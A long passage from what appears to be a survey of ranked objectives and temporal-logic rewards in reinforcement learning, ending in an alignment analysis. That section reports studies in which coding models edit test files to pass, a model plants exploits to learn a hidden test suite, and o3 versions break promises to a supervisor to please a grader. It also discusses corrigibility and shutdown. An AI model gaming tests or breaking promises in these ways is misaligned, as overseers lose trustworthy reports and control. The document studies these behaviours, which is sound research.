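Qiu and colleagues keep the ordinary half-spaces and prove convergence for small enough steps. For each higher reward i, the step size is limited to 2(gᵢ · d)/(Lᵢ|d|²), where Lᵢ bounds how quickly the gradient changes. But if the projection was needed and made d perpendicular to gᵢ, this limit is 0, so the guarantee doesn't cover a step of any positive size.

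They also choose at random, for each update, how far down the ranking to go. If the draw is 2, the agent improves the second objective while protecting the first, and ignores the rest. The random choice stops the agent from training mostly on low-ranked objectives. If no useful update direction exists, the agent moves up one level in the ranking.

In the main experiment, a simulated agent had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal behind it, in that order of priority. The table gives average returns over ten training runs.

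| Method | Stay on map | Avoid obstacle | Reach goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| Skalse, Hammond and colleagues | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG-RL without random choice of level | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method avoided the obstacle in all runs, but it ranks last if these averages are compared strictly, because it scored 98 rather than 100 on the top objective. Qiu and colleagues reasonably attribute the difference to leftover random exploration, but this means that even comparing the finished policies requires a tolerance.

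The same happened with a simulated humanoid trained to stay upright, move forward and save effort, in that order of priority. LPPG-RL scored 108 for moving forward, compared with 62 for ordinary PPO trained on a weighted sum of the rewards. For staying upright, LPPG-RL scored lower than PPO, 543 compared with 571, although the ranges overlapped.

### Worst-case costs before total costs

Sometimes the top priority is to minimize the highest cost of any single step. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of cost with ordinary summed costs in a known MDP. The agent must also satisfy a temporal-logic formula over finite runs.

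The usual equations for computing values fail when the objective is the expected maximum cost of a step. Suppose the next step costs 50 and the worst later step costs either 0 or 100, with equal probability. The expected maximum is (50 + 100)/2 = 75, but an algorithm that stores only the expected worst later cost, 50, would compute max(50, 50) = 50. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the highest cost so far, m, to the state. After a step costing 90, the agent can then take into account that a step costing 80 won't raise the maximum.

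This gives the agent another reason to postpone. Once it has incurred a cost of m, further steps with a cost of m or less add no penalty, so it may circle forever rather than pass through a higher-cost gate to its goal. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues set a limit of 200 steps and a penalty of a million for failing to reach the goal in time. In their grid world, the agent can slip on any move, so no policy guarantees that it arrives in time. The penalty makes failure rare, but its size is another number the designer has to choose.

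The algorithm computes the best worst-case value in each state, keeps the actions whose values are within a tolerance ε of it, and minimises the total cost using only those actions. Over 200 steps, the loss on the top objective can reach 200ε.

In the tests, most cells cost 20, and the agent had to pass through one of two gateways, which cost 90 and 30. It chose the one that cost 30, and did so again when the formula required it to visit three places in order and avoid a fourth.

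### Language models with ranked objectives

Developers of language models also have ranked objectives, since a short, clear solution to a mathematics problem is of little use if it is wrong. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, first train specialist models on separate rewards and then combine them in a single student. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word). Their method chooses the teacher as follows:

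1. The student writes several answers to each problem, and the training program scores each answer on every reward.
2. For each answer, the program finds the highest-ranked objective on which it falls short. On a reward with fixed grades, this means scoring below the maximum. On a continuous one, it means scoring below the average for that problem.
3. The specialist for that objective becomes the teacher. If the answer passes every check, the student keeps its current behaviour.
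4. At each token, the program removes any part of the teacher's correction that opposes the specialists for higher objectives. This works like the gradient projection described earlier, but on token probabilities instead of network parameters.

Jang and colleagues tested this on models with about 30 billion parameters, using problems from three mathematics competitions. In the larger experiment, four specialists covered five objectives, listed below in order of priority. On each objective, 0% is the starting model's score and 100% is the best specialist's score.

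| Method | Correct answer | Correct reasoning | Checking | Efficiency | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.6% | 88.6% | −6.8% | −2.4% | 28.0% |
| Without projection | 54.0% | 69.5% | −18.4% | 4.3% | 39.7% |
| Teacher chosen at random | −53.7% | −2.0% | −39.6% | 53.8% | 75.6% |
| Other rewards count only if answer is correct | 57.1% | 55.7% | 3.2% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | −373.4% | −265.0% | −161.5% | 95.1% | 182.1% |
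| Reasoning specialist alone | 100% | 100% | 7.7% | −8.9% | 13.0% |

Under the equally weighted sum, which has no priority order, the model's average answer length fell from 16,300 to 6,200 tokens and its accuracy fell from 71.1% to 55.9%. Weighting correctness 25 times as heavily brought accuracy back to 70.0%.

The table's percentages make some small differences look large. The best specialist's accuracy was only four percentage points above the starting model's, so 90.6% and 57.1% correspond to accuracies of 74.8% and about 73.4%. The standard error for the full method was 15 points on the table's scale, and the four-specialist result comes from one training run.

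Under strict priority, the reasoning specialist would beat the combined model because it scores higher on the first three objectives. The combined model's gain in brevity would matter only if the comparison allowed some tolerance on the top two objectives, and even then its lower score on checking, the third objective, would count against it. A smaller experiment with two specialists was more clearly successful. The student matched the better specialist on correctness and reasoning and gained 46.9% on brevity, compared with that specialist's 39.2%. Projection had little effect there because it could apply to only 0.6% of the training examples.

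Jang and colleagues describe the method as a local heuristic with no guarantee of lexicographic optimality. They also acknowledge that strict routing can leave the lower-ranked specialists with too few answers to correct.

### A checklist reward that reverses its priorities

*EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a four-billion-parameter model to write research proposals. Another model judges each proposal on nine yes-or-no items. The five primary items are grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, awareness of risks, and a sound method. The other four are layout, writing, innovation, and length.

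The paper calls its reward lexicographic. If a proposal meets at least four primary items, the reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, the reward is the total number of primary and secondary items it meets. This is meant to give the model plenty of feedback early in training and then stop the secondary items from diluting the signal. But the printed formula reverses the priority. The last column of the table gives an alternative that counts each primary item as 5 and each secondary item as 1.

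| Primary items met | Secondary items met | Printed reward | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 29 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

A proposal that fails two of the five primary items can score 7, while one that meets all five always scores 5. If the model fixes one of the two failures, its reward drops from 7 to 4.

Training still improved the model's proposals, which met about 3.2 primary items on average after one round of feedback, compared with 2.7 for the untrained model. The share of proposals within the length limits fell from 33% to 18%, which the paper attributes to its priority order. But for any proposal with three or fewer primary items, the reward as printed weights length and feasibility equally, so the fall is weak evidence that the priority order worked.

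The alternative puts individual proposals in the right order because one primary item outweighs all four secondary ones. This is a simple case of the weight rule, because scores are whole numbers and the smallest difference is known. However, training maximises the *average* reward, so a model trained on the alternative would still accept up to a 20% risk of failing one more primary item in return for certainly meeting one more secondary item. A larger weight would reduce the acceptable risk but never to zero, since maximising the average of any single number satisfies the continuity axiom, which strict priority violates.

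## Temporal logics that measure how well a requirement is met

Most of the methods so far treat a formula as either true or false of a run, and express degree only through a separate reward, cost or probability. A designer can instead change the logic so that the formula assigns each run a number, which a learning algorithm can use as a reward.

### Robustness scores

Signal temporal logic (STL) builds formulas from inequalities on measured quantities, such as "the nearest person is more than 2 metres away", and attaches time limits to its operators. In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2017) find compulsory time limits awkward for robots, because someone who wants a robot to put a beer in the fridge rarely knows how many seconds opening the door should take. Their truncated LTL makes the limits optional and applies to finite runs of any length.

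Both logics give a run a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it:

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| x < c | c − x |
| not φ | minus the score of φ |
| φ and ψ | the lower of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | the higher of the two scores |
| always φ | the lowest score of φ at any step |
| eventually φ | the highest score of φ at any step |

Suppose a robot must always keep more than 2 metres away from a person and eventually get within 0.5 metres of a goal. One short run looks like this, with all distances in metres:

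| Step | Distance to person | Score for keeping away | Distance to goal | Score for reaching goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | −5.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | −3.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.5 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

"Always keep away" scores 0.3, the lowest number in its column, and "eventually reach the goal" scores 0.4, the highest in its column. The whole formula scores 0.3.

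A robot that stays at its starting point scores −5.5, and each metre it moves towards the goal raises the score by 1. A true-or-false reward would give it no such guidance. But step 2 alone determines the score of the run in the table. The robot could stay 10 metres from the person at every other step and still score 0.3. If it were 1.9 metres away at step 2, it would score −0.1, the same as if it stayed 1.9 metres away throughout.

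The score also depends on the units. If the designer measured the distance to the person in centimetres and the distance to the goal in metres, "always keep away" would score 30 and the whole formula 0.4. The robot would still satisfy the formula, but it could raise its score only by stopping closer to the goal. The choice of units therefore acts like hidden weights. Li and colleagues met this problem when they taught a robot arm to put bread in a toaster. The gripper's position ran from 0 to 100, so they rescaled its scores to match those of the other conditions.

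Li and colleagues trained a simulated three-jointed arm to visit three goals in order without hitting obstacles. The robustness score worked considerably better as a reward than a hand-tuned one based on distances, and the arm learned nothing useful from a reward for discrete events. On an easier task with one goal, the hand-tuned reward did about as well as the robustness score. They judged every agent by robustness, which favours the agent trained on that score, though a positive score guarantees that the run satisfied the formula.

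When outcomes are uncertain, a policy with a high average score can still often violate the formula. Similarly, ACQL could accept a risky action whose expected safety margin was positive.

### Scoring a run before it ends

The agents in those experiments received their score only at the end of an episode, because a minimum or maximum over the whole run depends on every step. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, reward the agent at every step. Their monitor stores the lowest and highest values so far in registers, and each reward is the formula's current value times a weight. The designer has to put every basic property on the same scale, from 0 to 1. For a pole balanced on a cart, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians.

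If the run violates a safety formula, the monitor replaces all later rewards, including those for other formulas, with zero or a fixed penalty. This deters violations strongly early in an episode but only weakly near the end. If the replacement is zero, an agent that violates the formula on the last step loses only that step's reward.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared their monitor with a true-or-false version and with each environment's handwritten reward. The table gives the average task completion percentage for 5 of the 12 environments.

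| Environment | Handwritten reward | True-or-false monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Taxi | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |

The quantitative monitor beat the true-or-false monitor in every environment except Frozen Lake, often by only a point or two. On small grids, straight-line measures of progress ignore obstacles and can lead the agent in the wrong direction. The handwritten reward did best of the three in nine environments. Adalat and Belardinelli define the agent's state without the registers, so two situations that look identical to the agent can produce different rewards.

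*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) instead computes an interval that must contain the final score. After step 2 of the run above, the final score for "always keep away" can be anywhere between −2 and 0.3. The lower limit is −2 because the distance can't fall below zero. A reward machine changes state when one end of the interval crosses a threshold. The designer still writes the machine by hand. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues recommend formulas that cover only a few steps, because the interval for a long formula gives little information about the final score until the episode is nearly over.

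*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) builds a reward machine automatically from any STL formula. For example, if a robot must return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit to a target, the machine starts a new clock at every visit and keeps a list of these clocks. When the formula requires two things at once, the machine splits a probability weight between them. The reward is proportional to the weight in accepting states. To account for margins, the method treats positions as if they were measured with noise, so a position exactly on a boundary counts as half inside and one further in counts as more.

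A policy with the maximum return of 1 provably satisfies the formula with probability 1. A lower return is harder to interpret, because a run that meets one of two obligations and fails the other violates the formula but can still collect about half the reward. The list of obligations has a fixed capacity, and the machine treats any obligation that doesn't fit as a failure.

In the tests, a position signal had to rise above 3, later fall below −3, return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit, and never leave the range from −6 to 6. The best possible robustness score is 1.5, because 4.5, the midpoint between the target's edge at 3 and the limit at 6, is 1.5 from each. Across five simulated environments, the new method reached optimal or nearly optimal satisfaction rates within 400,000 steps. Agents trained on robustness scores, with either a window of past observations or a recurrent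 network as memory, did much worse when the 30-step rule applied. A version of the machine without the imaginary noise satisfied the formula almost as often as the new method, but usually by smaller margins.

### Correct values and a task never done

Even a perfectly computed score may not be enough for an agent to know when to act. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) shows this with an example that has two states, 0 and 1. Action 0 takes the agent to state 0, and action 1 takes it to state 1. The formula is "eventually reach state 1", which scores 1 if the agent gets there and 0 otherwise.

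| Action in state 0 | Best score still possible afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 |

Both values are correct, since an agent that chooses action 0 can still choose action 1 next time. But a greedy policy can take any action with the highest value, so it may choose action 0 at every step. It then never reaches state 1 and scores 0, although the best achievable score was 1 throughout. This can happen without any competing reward for waiting, because the maximum over time is the same whether the agent reaches state 1 now or later.

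To fix this, So and colleagues add a countdown. They find the shortest deadline that doesn't lower the best possible score, then choose the best action for that deadline. In state 0, the best possible score is 0 with a deadline of zero steps and 1 with a deadline of one step. Only action 1 achieves the score of 1, so the agent moves immediately. In larger problems, it takes the quickest of the routes with the best score.

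The defect affects "until" and "eventually", which is a special case of "until". A greedy policy is safe for "always p", where p is a condition on the current state. For "always (p until q)", which can require infinitely many visits, the repaired policy repeatedly completes the tasks in a fixed order. The proofs assume that each action has only one possible outcome and that the basic conditions take finitely many scores.

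The values can also be used to filter another policy's actions. The filter allows an action if the agent could still satisfy the formula afterwards, and otherwise replaces it with the best action. An agent could keep a task possible forever without completing it, so So and colleagues guarantee success only for formulas in which every "until" has a deadline. They also flew a small drone with a filter for a formula that required repeated visits without a deadline, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The drone completed the task with this filter, but got trapped or crashed when it had no filter or one that only enforced safety.

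### Discounting delay

Penalizing delay also gives an agent a reason to act now rather than later. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) does this with geometric LTL, in which each operator has a time window that closes with probability θ at each step. "Eventually A" fails if the window closes before the agent reaches A, and "always A" succeeds if the window closes before A fails. With θ = 0.1, the window lasts ten steps on average, so a goal 20 steps away counts as reached only about one time in eight.

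They wanted a task description that works in every environment, which a reward for the current state often can't provide. In their example, the agent has to reach a goal without entering a bad state. Action a₁ passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. Action a₂ gets stuck in a bad state forever with probability p and otherwise reaches the goal cleanly, so it is the only action that can succeed. Let the goal give a reward of 1 and each step in a bad state cost r, with a discount factor of 0.8. Then a₁ is worth 0.8 − r and a₂ is worth 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr, so the agent chooses a₂ only if

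r · (1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. At p = 0.3 the bracket is negative and no penalty works, because a larger penalty lowers the return of the agent that gets stuck more than that of the agent that passes through. Under the geometric formula "no bad state until the goal", a₂ always scores higher, since the formula tracks whether the agent has already entered a bad state.

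Random expiry also makes learning possible, because a tiny change in the transition probabilities no longer flips the value from 1 to 0. If an agent in a good state has a probability p of leaving it at each step, the geometric "always stay" has a value of roughly θ/(θ + p). With θ = 0.01 and a one-in-a-million risk per step, the value is 0.9999. The agent is still certain to leave eventually, but "always" now means "for about the next hundred steps".

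The original paper left the meaning of nested operators unclear. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* later defined it by treating each expiry as a random event in an ordinary LTL formula and proved that PAC guarantees are possible for the whole logic.

*Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) had already introduced a version without random windows. If the agent reaches A after n steps, the discounted "eventually A" has the value η(n), where η is any function that falls steadily to 0, such as 0.99ⁿ or 1/(n + 1). "And" takes the lower of its two parts' values, as in robustness scores. The designer can combine discounted operators with ordinary ones. For example, an ordinary "always" in front of a discounted "eventually A" scores a run by its longest wait for A. With η(n) = 0.99ⁿ, a robot whose longest wait is 10 steps scores 0.90, and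 a single wait of 100 steps would lower this to 0.37. A robot whose waits grow without limit scores 0, even if it returns to A infinitely often.

This formula therefore rules out the endless postponement that GF A allows. Like a repeated deadline, though, it can become impossible to meet when moves fail at random, and every policy then scores 0. Almagor and colleagues prove that, for systems without randomness and with exponential discounting, checking whether the value reaches a threshold is no harder than ordinary LTL model checking. Adding an operator that averages two values makes some questions undecidable.

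*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* applies to MDPs a variant of LTL in which every temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1. "Always A" then has the value 1 − λⁿ if A first fails at step n. With λ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to first touch the wire at step 459 scores 0.99 for "never touch the wire".

Discounting also gives contradictory requirements a score. "Always stay in room A, and eventually leave room A" cannot be satisfied in LTL, but here a robot that leaves at step k scores the lower of 1 − λᵏ and λᵏ. At λ = 0.99, the best choice is to leave after 69 steps, for a score of about 0.5. If a designer wrote the contradiction by mistake, the robot would follow this compromise and the designer would get no error message.

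When a requirement uses several discount factors, the best balance between two of its parts can depend on how long the agent has already waited, so an optimal policy may need unlimited memory. Finite memory is enough for a near-optimal policy. At λ = 0.99, everything after 459 steps changes the value by less than 0.01, so a learner can treat the task as 459 steps long and give PAC guarantees. However, the method in the proof stores every label seen so far, so even a single proposition allows 2⁴⁵⁹ histories.

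If all the factors are equal, a finite reward machine is enough. "Or" is the difficult case because its value is the larger of two sums that are still growing. The machine stores one sum's lead over the other, divided by λⁿ. Once this number reaches 1, the smaller sum can't catch up, and the machine stops tracking it.

### Ranking failures

When a car can't obey every rule, margins and delays don't determine which one it should break. If a parked van blocks the right-hand lane, a planner that requires the car to "always stay in the right lane" finds no solution. Minimum-violation planning looks for the least bad plan instead. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) takes a list of formulas ordered by priority and searches for a run that satisfies as many high-priority ones as possible.

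*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) also grades how badly a trajectory breaks its safety rules. Among trajectories that reach the goal, it minimises a "level of unsafety" and breaks ties by minimising an ordinary cost. If the level is the time spent in the wrong lane, a car would choose a 40-second trip with 3 seconds in that lane over a 35-second trip with 5 seconds in it. Reaching the goal ranks above every rule, so the car would break even the most important one if it had no other way to arrive. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes this kind of planning for known models in which the outcome of each action is certain. The planner can therefore compare violations exactly, without the near-ties that cause problems for learning algorithms.

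*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses robustness scores with ranked rules. An ordinary planner first tries to satisfy every rule, and the minimum-violation planner takes over only if that fails. A safety operator or an automated checker should then approve the manoeuvre. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. The paper requires that a score of zero or more always means the car obeys the rule. Some scores may be negative even when the car obeys the rule, which errs on the safe side.

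The ranking can also be part of the formula. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2023) adds two connectives to LTL on finite runs. An ordered disjunction of "fetch coffee" and "fetch tea" means fetching coffee if possible and tea otherwise. A prioritised conjunction of "avoid the wire" and "fetch the mail" ranks runs lexicographically, with runs that do both first, then those that only avoid the wire, then those that only fetch the mail, and then those that do neither.

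For planning, the paper converts satisfaction into a number between 0 and 1. Maximising the average of such a number over uncertain outcomes would reintroduce trade-offs between the priorities, as with the checklist reward for research proposals.

*Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024) allows some outcomes to be left unranked against each other. In one example, the user prefers reaching a to reaching b and to reaching neither, but doesn't compare the last two. The automaton for this preference records which of the satisfied formulas are the most preferred, so a run that reaches both places counts the same as one that reaches only a. If a can't be reached, a policy that reaches b and one that reaches neither are both most preferred, and the specification doesn't determine which to choose.

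## What the approach offers AI alignment and where it falls short

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their designers intend. One part, outer alignment, is stating the right goal in a form a machine can use. The other, inner alignment, is making sure that training produces a system that pursues the stated goal. Ranked temporal requirements contribute mainly to outer alignment.

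Joar Skalse, who proved the limits on Markov rewards with Abate, thinks it is still an open question which language to express goals in. The default is a single reward that depends only on the latest step, with exponential discounting. Skalse thinks this is probably a reasonable choice, but wants researchers to compare it with alternatives such as temporal logic and multiple objectives, on what they can express and how easily people can use them. The choice matters most for systems that go beyond human examples. A program that imitates strong chess players may become slightly better than any of them, but it needs something to maximise in order to invent new strategies. Skalse also wants safety guarantees that rest on explicit assumptions other people can check, as the theorems about ranked requirements do.

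In 2016 OpenAI described an agent that had learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared. This is a well-known example of a badly stated goal, and Hahn and colleagues would repair it by requiring the boat to finish the race. They don't expect this requirement to prevent other ways of gaming the reward, which they say nobody can eliminate in advance. They treat each case as a clue to a constraint that the designer left out, so somebody has to notice the behavior before anybody writes the formula that rules it out.

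The comparison with a Ulysses contract is more ambitious. Under strict priority, no reward can outweigh a violation, but a requirement to do something infinitely often still allows delay. In the story, Ulysses must stay at the mast until the ship has passed the sirens, which is a safety requirement, and the ropes enforce it whatever he wants at the time. A shield, which replaces forbidden actions, is closer to those ropes than a requirement the agent has learned to value.

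### An argument in five premises

The case that a ranked formal specification makes an agent safe needs five premises:

1. The designer can write the requirement down.
2. Sensors or programs can reliably detect the basic propositions it contains.
3. The environment fits the model that the proofs assume.
4. Training yields an agent that pursues the specification.
5. Strict priority is what the designer wants.

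If all five hold, the agent meets the top requirement with the highest probability any policy can achieve, and it won't reduce that probability to do better on anything ranked lower.

### Writing the requirement down

The requirement "do no serious harm" has no obvious temporal-logic formula, and a designer who lists particular harms will forget some. The agent gives no weight to harms missing from the list, so it may cause one of them for a very small gain.

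*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) shows the problem on a small scale. An agent has to cross a nine-room building through a middle region, part of which is a trap it can't escape. The specification is logically correct but too coarse to learn from. The paper's tool, AutoSpec, uses the agent's runs to find the starting points from which the agent fails, and removes them from the region. Any run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original.

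AutoSpec refines a specification only when the agent's success rate is too low. If the designer forgot to mention a bystander, the agent can injure the bystander and still succeed every time, so AutoSpec would not correct the specification.

The best response to the difficulty of formalising all of human ethics is to specify narrower requirements, such as that an agent stop when someone presses a button. This leaves many harms uncovered, but it gives people a chance to intervene when they see one.

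### Detecting the propositions

To apply a formula about working code, a system must check whether the code works, usually by running automatic tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied two language models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, with a reward for solutions that passed the tests. Both models learned to edit the test files. "Eventually the tests pass" was then true, and no choice of temporal operators would have helped, because the label "the tests pass" did not reliably indicate that the code worked.

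Strict priority makes a faulty label more dangerous. If "the tests pass" ranks above everything else, the agent will sacrifice any amount of the lower-ranked objectives, including any reward for honest work, to make the label true.

The designer can respond by moving the tests out of the agent's reach and adding the requirement "never edit a test file". This works against an exploit the designer already knows about. But Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the research organisation METR, in which the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. A rule against that needs its own detector. Some propositions are much easier to detect than others, and "the power switch is off" is a safer basis for a top-priority requirement than "the code is correct".

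### Fitting the environment to the model

Most of the proofs assume finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and an agent that can see which state it is in. These assumptions roughly hold in an office with a dangling wire, but not when the agent negotiates with people, because people learn from its behaviour and change their own. The designer could add these people's memories and beliefs to the state, but the agent can't observe them.

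For a finite MDP and a finite-memory policy, a model checker can determine whether an agent will ever resist human correction. Without a finite model, no program can decide this for every agent and environment, as Nayebi (2025) proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. The proof constructs an agent that misbehaves only if an arbitrary computer program halts, so a program that could always predict the misbehaviour would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

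Nayebi suggests checking only a limited number of steps, and says a randomised procedure can do this efficiently. But a check that samples runs would still miss rare violations. For example, an agent that misbehaves only when 50 fair coins all land heads would almost certainly pass a billion trials.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the model of the world is. Defenders can fairly reply that every safety argument relies on some model, and that an explicit one is easier to criticise. An engineer can ask, for example, whether the wire really disables the robot one time in five. But estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million fault may take millions of trials.

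### Pursuing the specification or the reward

The theorems about translating requirements into rewards show that a policy with the highest reward meets the requirement in the environment the designer modelled. They don't establish what a trained system will do elsewhere. This hardly matters for a small Q-learning agent, since a model checker can examine its whole policy. It matters more for a large language model, which may have learned that a grader scores its answers and may aim for the grader's approval. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, such a model acts exactly like one that aims to do the task properly, so training can't distinguish between them.

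Højmark and colleagues found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

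| Version of o3 | Copy that believed the grader rewards finishing | Copy that believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% |
| late | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted. A model that put its developers' wishes first would have done the opposite, because the leadership and the grader always had opposite preferences in the documents.

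Højmark and colleagues gave similar documents, about a harmless matter of coding style, to the two models that had edited their tests. Before one model learned to cheat, changing which style the grader supposedly preferred shifted its choices by an average of 33 percentage points; afterwards, the shift was 86 points. For the other model, it rose from 2 points to 15. A label that a model can fake may therefore do lasting damage, by training the model to follow the grader's apparent preferences in general.

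The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The evidence is still a serious problem for the fourth premise, because a perfect formula would also reach a language model as a score.

One reply is to keep the automaton and a shield running after training. A shield blocks a forbidden action regardless of why the agent chose it. But it needs reliable labels and a good model of the environment, so this reply makes the argument depend more on its second and third premises. Skalse says that research on specifying goals doesn't solve inner alignment, and that inner alignment may be the bigger problem.

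### Whether anyone wants strict priority

Suppose a hospital ranks "never hit a person" above "deliver medicine" for its robot. If each delivery carries a one-in-a-billion risk of a collision and staying in the cupboard carries none, then under strict priority the robot never leaves the cupboard, however many patients need medicine. This problem is common because almost every real-world action slightly changes the probability of almost everything, so options hardly ever tie exactly on the top objective, which is when lower objectives would affect the choice.

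A trained robot would probably deliver the medicine anyway, but only because it had failed to learn what the designer specified. Its weights are finite, and it can't detect a difference of one in a billion.

The standard reply is to set a threshold, for example by counting safety only up to a probability of 0.9999 over the robot's lifetime. The robot can then make about 100,000 deliveries before it uses up its permitted risk and must stop. With 10,000 such robots, about one collision should be expected. To set the threshold, the hospital has to decide how many accidents it will accept, the kind of judgement that strict priority seemed to make unnecessary.

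A threshold also creates odd incentives on either side of it. While the robot has some of its allowance left, it gains nothing from extra safety, so it will take a riskier corridor to save a second. If the hospital becomes so crowded that even the best policy reaches only 0.9998, strict priority applies again, and the robot will give up every delivery for a one-in-a-billion improvement in safety.

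For the hospital robot, a large finite weight seems closer to what people want than strict priority. If a collision counts as a million times worse than a missed delivery, the robot delivers whenever the risk of a collision is below about one in a million. Strict priority is easier to justify when the lower-priority reward has no upper limit, or when someone could inflate it to lure the agent into a violation, because a large enough reward can outweigh any finite weight. A designer can also remove that danger by capping the lower-priority reward.

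### Nayebi's ranked utilities

Nayebi's proposal for general AI systems uses this last method. It aims for corrigibility, meaning that an agent lets people correct it or shut it down. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities. The weights in the table are invented, but they satisfy Nayebi's conditions when the task utility lies between −1 and 1 and the impact penalty is either 0 or 1.

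| Utility | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | 7 |
| Switch access | minus any expected change in whether the off switch works | 5 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Low impact | minus the average change in a set of other measures, such as whether the power stays on | 3 |
| Task | how well the task goes | 1 |

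An agent that waits for approval but lies, has the greatest possible impact and does as badly as it can on the task scores 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. An honest agent that acts without approval and does the task perfectly scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so waiting always scores higher. For a game with a single round, Nayebi proves that every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and has the least possible impact. It does as well as it can on the task within those limits.

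This doesn't make the agent beneficial. Nayebi notes that if the human approves everything, a perfectly corrigible agent can carry out a harmful action. The proof of net benefit assumes a vigilant overseer, who switches the agent off whenever shutdown has the higher expected utility given what they know. This is hard to sustain over many rounds, because every action without approval counts as a failure. An agent that takes thousands of steps a day would need thousands of decisions from its overseer.

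Nayebi also extends the theorem to many rounds, but the conditions are much stricter than they look. The penalty for misbehaving now has to exceed anything the agent could gain later. With discount factor λ, each safety margin must be larger than 2Wλ/(1 − λ), where W is the sum of the weights (with the task weight multiplied by the largest possible task utility). The margin for low impact is at most its own weight, α₄. The three weights above it are larger, so W is more than 4α₄. This gives

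α₄ > 8α₄ · λ/(1 − λ),

which holds only if λ is below 1/9. Such an agent barely plans ahead. Nayebi's appendix gives a limit of 1/3 for the corresponding case, because it raises α₄ without counting the higher weights that have to rise with it.

For larger discount factors λ, Nayebi recommends clipping the rewards. But if clipping keeps every step's reward between −R and R, the largest possible penalty at one step is 2R, and the proof needs that penalty to exceed 2Rλ/(1 − λ). This is possible only when λ is below 1/2, so the proof doesn't cover the values near 1 that designers normally use.

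Another difficulty is that the bound on the probability of failure multiplies the learning errors by 1 + 1/λ + 1/λ² + …, with one term per round. If λ is below 1/9, this factor exceeds 400 million after ten rounds. The guarantee of net benefit over many rounds is even weaker, because it applies only if the expected task utility is at its maximum in every safe round and there is no error.

The result for one round still holds despite these objections, and it shows that finite weights can enforce a priority order when the designer knows the range of every utility. Nayebi acknowledges that accurate signals for truthfulness and impact still have to be learned, and that the current ones work for chats of about 4,000 tokens but not for agents that work for hours. The proof assumes those signals are available, so it doesn't solve the problem of detecting truthfulness and impact.

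### Microsoft's written order

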